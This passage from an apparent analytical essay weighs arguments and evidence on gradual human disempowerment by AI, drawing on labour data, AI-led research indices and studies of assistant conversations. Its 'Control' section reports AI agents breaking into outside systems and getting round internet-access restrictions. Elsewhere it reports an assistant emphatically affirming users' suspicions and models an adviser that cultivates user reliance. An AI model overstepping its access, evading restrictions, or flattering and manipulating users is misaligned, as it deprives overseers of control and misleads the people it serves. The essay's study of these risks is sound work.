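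Pettit's argument is harder to answer. If AI systems could interfere with people at will, people would be unfree however much the AI systems enjoyed their own lives. Barnett could reply that the gain to the AI systems was worth it, but he would be conceding that people had lost something. It might also be possible to share power without anyone dominating anyone else. Suppose AI voters outnumbered people by 99 to 1, every voter had an equal vote, and the law protected everyone's basic liberties. People would have little influence as a group but might still be free. Equal votes alone would not guarantee their freedom because, as Pettit observes, a persistent minority can have equal votes but very little influence.

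Barnett replies directly to the relative version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, accepting their forecast but disputing that the result would be bad. The reply does not cover their absolute version, or Drago and Laine's prediction that most people will be unable to support themselves, because Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment in a way that excludes those outcomes.

### Why permanence matters

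*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) counts prosperous people as disempowered only if they have permanently lost meaningful influence. Depending on AI, delegating decisions for a time or losing control for a limited period is not enough.

Suppose a city lets an AI system run its buses for ten years. The city has merely delegated the work if the council can vote to end the arrangement, other suppliers exist, and some people still know how to run a bus network. If all three conditions have gone and cannot be restored, the loss may be permanent. Humanity's loss would be permanent only if the same were true of far more important decisions across the whole world.

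The paper distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. People living under a temporary AI administration might have almost no influence but a 95% chance of getting it back. Another population might still have a fair amount of influence but only a 20% chance of keeping or recovering it in the long run. The second population is in more danger, even though it has more influence now. Neither probability shows that a permanent loss has happened, nor would a failure to recover by a particular date. Anyone who argues that a loss would be permanent has to explain why people would remain unable to recover their influence, and the incentives that made them give it up are only part of that explanation.

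"Permanent" also cannot sensibly mean that recovery is impossible. Greaves's dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, and it would be odd to say that this chance stops it from being a catastrophe. The October paper asks whether people have any realistic way to regain their influence. That test is more useful, but people can disagree about what is realistic. The paper also concedes that calling the loss existential involves moral judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

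Permanence matters a great deal to the arguments from potential and insurance. If people can reverse a loss of influence within ten years, most of humanity's future remains open. They can also stop bad policies from accumulating as they do in the table for people without influence. Pettit's complaint also applies to temporary losses. He holds that someone who later discovers she was in another's power for a time was not fully free during it. He could therefore object to ten years of unaccountable government by AI systems even if everyone prospered and the systems handed back power on schedule.

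## What living standards and other data can show

Data cannot show whether self-government has value beyond its effect on welfare. But much of the dispute is about forecasts, and the two sides disagree about which observations would count as evidence for or against them. A sceptic may take another prosperous decade as strong evidence against the risk arguments, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think an economic boom could hide people's loss of influence.

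### How far rising incomes should change a belief

Suppose Tom gives the gradual disempowerment argument a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, he thinks there is a 90% chance that incomes will rise over the next decade, because the boom comes first. If the sceptics are right, he thinks the chance is 95%. Incomes then rise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives his new belief in the argument:

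(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 19%

Ten years of growth have changed Tom's estimate by about one percentage point, because the sceptics' opponents predicted the growth almost as confidently as the sceptics did. The table compares this with the effect of other things he might observe, starting from 20% each time. All the probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Chance if the risk argument is right | Chance if the sceptics are right | Tom's belief afterwards |
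|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes rise | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| Incomes do not rise | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Heavy automation, and governments respond to voters as before | 30% | 85% | 8% |
| Heavy automation, and governments respond to voters less | 70% | 15% | 54% |

Evidence about governments changes Tom's belief much more because the two sides disagree about what it will show. Evidence about incomes would also change his belief a lot if he were judging Drago and Laine's forecast of widespread poverty. Suppose rising incomes after full automation had only a 20% chance if their argument were right, and still a 95% chance if the sceptics were right. Observing rising incomes would then cut a 20% belief in their argument to 5%.

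Proponents also cannot treat an economic boom as evidence for their arguments. They can explain why a boom does not refute those arguments, but Tom's belief still fell slightly when incomes rose.

### Could anything count against the argument?

Sceptics can fairly object that an argument compatible with prosperity may be compatible with any outcome. A proponent can say that rising incomes mask a loss of influence, that falling incomes show absolute disempowerment has begun, and that machines may have manipulated voters who say they are content. Each explanation might be true, but a proponent who has one for every outcome has not made a forecast.

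Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this complaint by proposing things to measure:

- **The economy:** labour's share of output, and a separate share for AI, distinct from both labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.
- **Culture:** how much widely consumed content people create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how well AI systems can influence people's emotions or invent ideologies.
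- **The state:** how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

They also want early warnings of losses in one area spreading to another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying.

These measures would make the argument easier to test, but Kulveit and colleagues give no numbers or dates for them. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question, and they acknowledge that many of the systems lack an outside reference point for measurement.

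Several of the measures also track AI use more closely than loss of influence. Suppose Amara runs a furniture company and an AI system chooses 90% of its suppliers. If she tells it to stop buying tropical timber and it does, she has as much influence over the company's purchases as before. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

The measure closest to the argument's main prediction is how well democratic mechanisms work. Researchers could record how often policy changes after public opinion shifts, then compare countries that automated quickly with countries that automated slowly. Proponents could commit in advance to giving up the claim that influence depends on economic relevance if machines did half the paid work in several democracies and policy still followed opinion as closely as before. This would answer the complaint that the argument can't be tested much better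 than a list of measures would.

### Economic relevance: labour's share and employment

Labour's share of output is the percentage of the value of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It was 53.0% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 53.8% for the same quarter of 2025.

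Small movements in this series mean little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* had reported a lower figure one quarter earlier. If 53.0% is the record low, the bureau must have revised that earlier figure up by at least 0.2 points, a quarter of the year's fall.

The longer decline is much larger, but AI cannot explain most of it. Labour's share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. By the third quarter of 2025 it had fallen about ten points, much of that before companies used generative AI widely. The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent influences.

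Labour's share of income also depends on how it is measured. Kulveit and colleagues cite a steady figure of around 60%. *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (Main Street Independent, 2026) uses a different series, based on Commerce Department data, in which workers' pay and benefits were less than half of gross domestic income. Anyone using labour's share as a test should choose one series beforehand and stay with it.

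Unemployment gives little sign that the economy has stopped needing people. The American rate was 4.2% in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*. Employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, but immigration policy, rather than falling demand for workers, could explain the slowdown. The number of foreign-born workers has fallen by more than a million since January 2025, by one organisation's count.

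The best evidence of an effect concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 81% of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025.

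Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

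Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate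 did not rise significantly either.

The two studies can both be right. If Daniel cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a hospital administrator, there is one fewer young programmer, but he is not unemployed. He may be disappointed and earn less, but employers still need his work. The risk arguments depend on people like him running out of other jobs, and neither study shows that happening.

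### Influence: work that AI leads

Governments do not publish a figure for how many decisions AI systems make. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

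The rise is strikingly fast, but it covers one company that is unusually keen to use AI and is rating its own product. It also measures who leads the work, not who decides what the work is for. Claude could lead 90% of the work and Anthropic's staff would have lost little influence, provided they could still choose the research questions and reject the results. But even with Claude leading 26%, they could lose a great deal if they approved whatever it proposed because nobody had time to check.

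A more useful index would record how often people overrule an AI system and what happens afterwards. If people rarely overrule it, the system may be doing what they want, or they may have stopped checking. Researchers could find out which by inserting deliberately bad proposals and seeing whether anyone objects.

### Disempowerment in conversations with an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* examines the disempowerment of individual people, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors are at Anthropic. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

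Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the study mainly rates the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one count as agreeing.

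Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the user voiced a suspicion and Claude emphatically agreed. Claude less often invented things outright. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

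The study also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude wrote for her. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates because people who later regret something may never return to say so.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

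*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from deference, lost agency and lost skill. Suppose a company plans to clear a forest and Mei, who values the forest, has to decide whether to object. If she defers to a botanist who accurately describes what lives there, she is not disempowered, because her beliefs are true and her judgement remains her own. If she asks an AI system to write her objection and it misstates her position, she is disempowered on that occasion, even though she could have written the letter herself. If an assistant manipulates her into caring only about the jobs the clearance would bring, she may campaign for it very effectively, but she is disempowered because she is using her agency for values that are not hers. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to form true beliefs, judge for herself or act on her values, so someone who can no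 longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered.

This definition leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Mei could understand the facts, keep her values and write an excellent letter to the government, but have no influence because the government no longer reads letters. She would still be situationally empowered by the study's definition. According to the study, a person can be empowered in this sense even if the world doesn't match her values.

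Between late 2024 and late 2025, the potential for disempowerment also became more common in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The cause is uncertain. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general, so a company that looked only at customer satisfaction could miss the problem or make it worse.

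### What a person can still secure

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a formal index for someone who takes advice from an AI system. It starts from what she can guarantee herself by her own choices, however bad the advice becomes:

*W* = max over her plans of (min over possible messages of *V*)

Here *V* is how well things go by the standards she had at the start. She chooses the best plan assuming that the adviser sends the worst messages. Oberman takes this worst-case approach from Pettit's account of freedom.

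The guarantee shrinks as she follows more of the advice without checking it. If *ε* is the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice, it changes from one round to the next by

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ),

where *η* is how strongly a message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The index of disempowerment is then

Dis = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice.

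Displacement is how far the adviser has already steered Leila into a worse situation. Suppose she could secure 80 without an adviser. She now follows one closely and gets 90, but if its advice turned bad she could guarantee only 50. Her situation is as good as before, so displacement is 0. Her lost guarantee is 80 − 50 = 30, and the credit for what she gets above her current guarantee is 90 − 50 = 40. The index is 0 + 30 − 40 = −10, which makes her look better off even though the middle term shows a loss of 30. A rising income could hide a similar loss.

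In Oberman's simplest example, an adviser that seeks approval gives up a little approval now to make the user more reliant, which brings more approval later. With one set of numbers, the later gain never outweighs the early loss in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. If the relationship never ends and reliance does not fade, the formulas imply that the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds and then stops. By then the user can guarantee only about 53% of what she could at first.

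Oberman offers no measurements. The model holds the user's wishes fixed and leaves out the skills she loses through disuse. It also scores only one person with one adviser, so adding up a billion of these scores would not show whether those people could still change their government's policy.

### Control: incidents and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, which was not part of their assigned task. OpenAI found about a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got round restrictions on its internet access.

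The developers then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

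The agents did things that nobody had authorised, so the developers had failed to direct them. But when the developers ordered training to stop, it apparently stopped. This is some evidence against the claim that competition already prevents companies from using the controls they have, but it is fairly weak, because a company loses much less from a two-week pause than from a two-year one.

The delay in July is more worrying than the number of incidents because a developer cannot stop an attack it does not know about, however well its off-switch works. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret, since it would rise if agents became less obedient, if companies ran more of them, or if companies reported incidents more honestly. Dividing serious incidents by the hours agents worked would correct only for companies running more agents.

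### Welfare: pay, incomes and consumption

Americans' hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune. Over the same period, labour's share of output fell by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. Workers therefore gained in absolute terms, since an hour's work bought more than it had a year earlier, but lost relative to total output. Both changes were very small.

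Quarterly figures can give a different impression from yearly ones. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that real hourly pay fell by 3.1% in the second quarter. The bureau states quarterly changes as annual rates, so pay fell by only about 0.8% within the quarter. A sceptic could cite the yearly rise and a proponent the quarterly fall, but neither figure is much evidence about AI.

Hourly pay also becomes a worse measure of welfare as automation advances, because it excludes dividends, pensions and government payments. In the town that stopped living on wages, pay collapsed while total income doubled. Household income after tax and household consumption are better measures, both adjusted for prices and reported separately for the poorer half of the population. Consumption is especially useful for tracking people who live on savings, since it shows what they can afford to use.

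Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and they expect this demand to matter less as AI systems make more of the decisions. If the share fell to 30%, people would direct a much smaller part of the economy through their purchases. They could still consume more than they do now, because 30% of an economy ten times larger is more than four times as much as 70% of the present one.

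Neither these series nor the two-century rise in incomes and life expectancy can show that prosperity will last. Christiano's worry that AI systems might optimise for the appearance of prosperity is a reason to check official figures against what people can observe directly, such as the condition of their homes and how long they wait for a doctor.

### Which way the figures would have to move

The two sides could agree now on what they would count as evidence for each view.

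| Loss | What to measure | Would favour the risk arguments | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic relevance | Labour's share; employment by age and occupation | The share falls for many years in most countries, and the gap spreads to experienced workers | The share levels off, and young people find other work at similar pay |
| Influence | How often policy follows public opinion; what happens when people overrule AI systems | Policy follows opinion less closely where automation is greatest | Policy follows opinion as closely as before, even where machines do most of the work |
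| Control | Serious incidents per hour of agents' work; time to discovery; length of pauses | Incidents become more frequent or take longer to discover, or developers stop pausing because rivals carry on | Incidents become rarer, and developers stay paused until they have fixed the cause |
| Welfare | Income and consumption of the poorer half; the cost of housing, food and energy | Necessities become unaffordable after people's work has lost its value | People live well for decades after their work has lost its value |

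Sceptics disagree with each other about the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working, so a labour share of 10% would be strong evidence against their view. Barnett expects wages to fall eventually, so he would hardly be surprised. The strongest evidence against the gradual disempowerment argument would be labour's share falling that far while governments still did what voters wanted, because the main cause it proposes would have occurred without the predicted effect.

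The rows also differ in how soon they could provide decisive evidence. Employment data arrive every month, and a developer might learn within days whether its agents had obeyed an order to stop. Evidence about governments would take years to gather, since researchers would need data from several elections in countries that had automated by different amounts. Researchers cannot begin the welfare test until people's work has lost most of its value, and by then people may have little influence left to act on the result.
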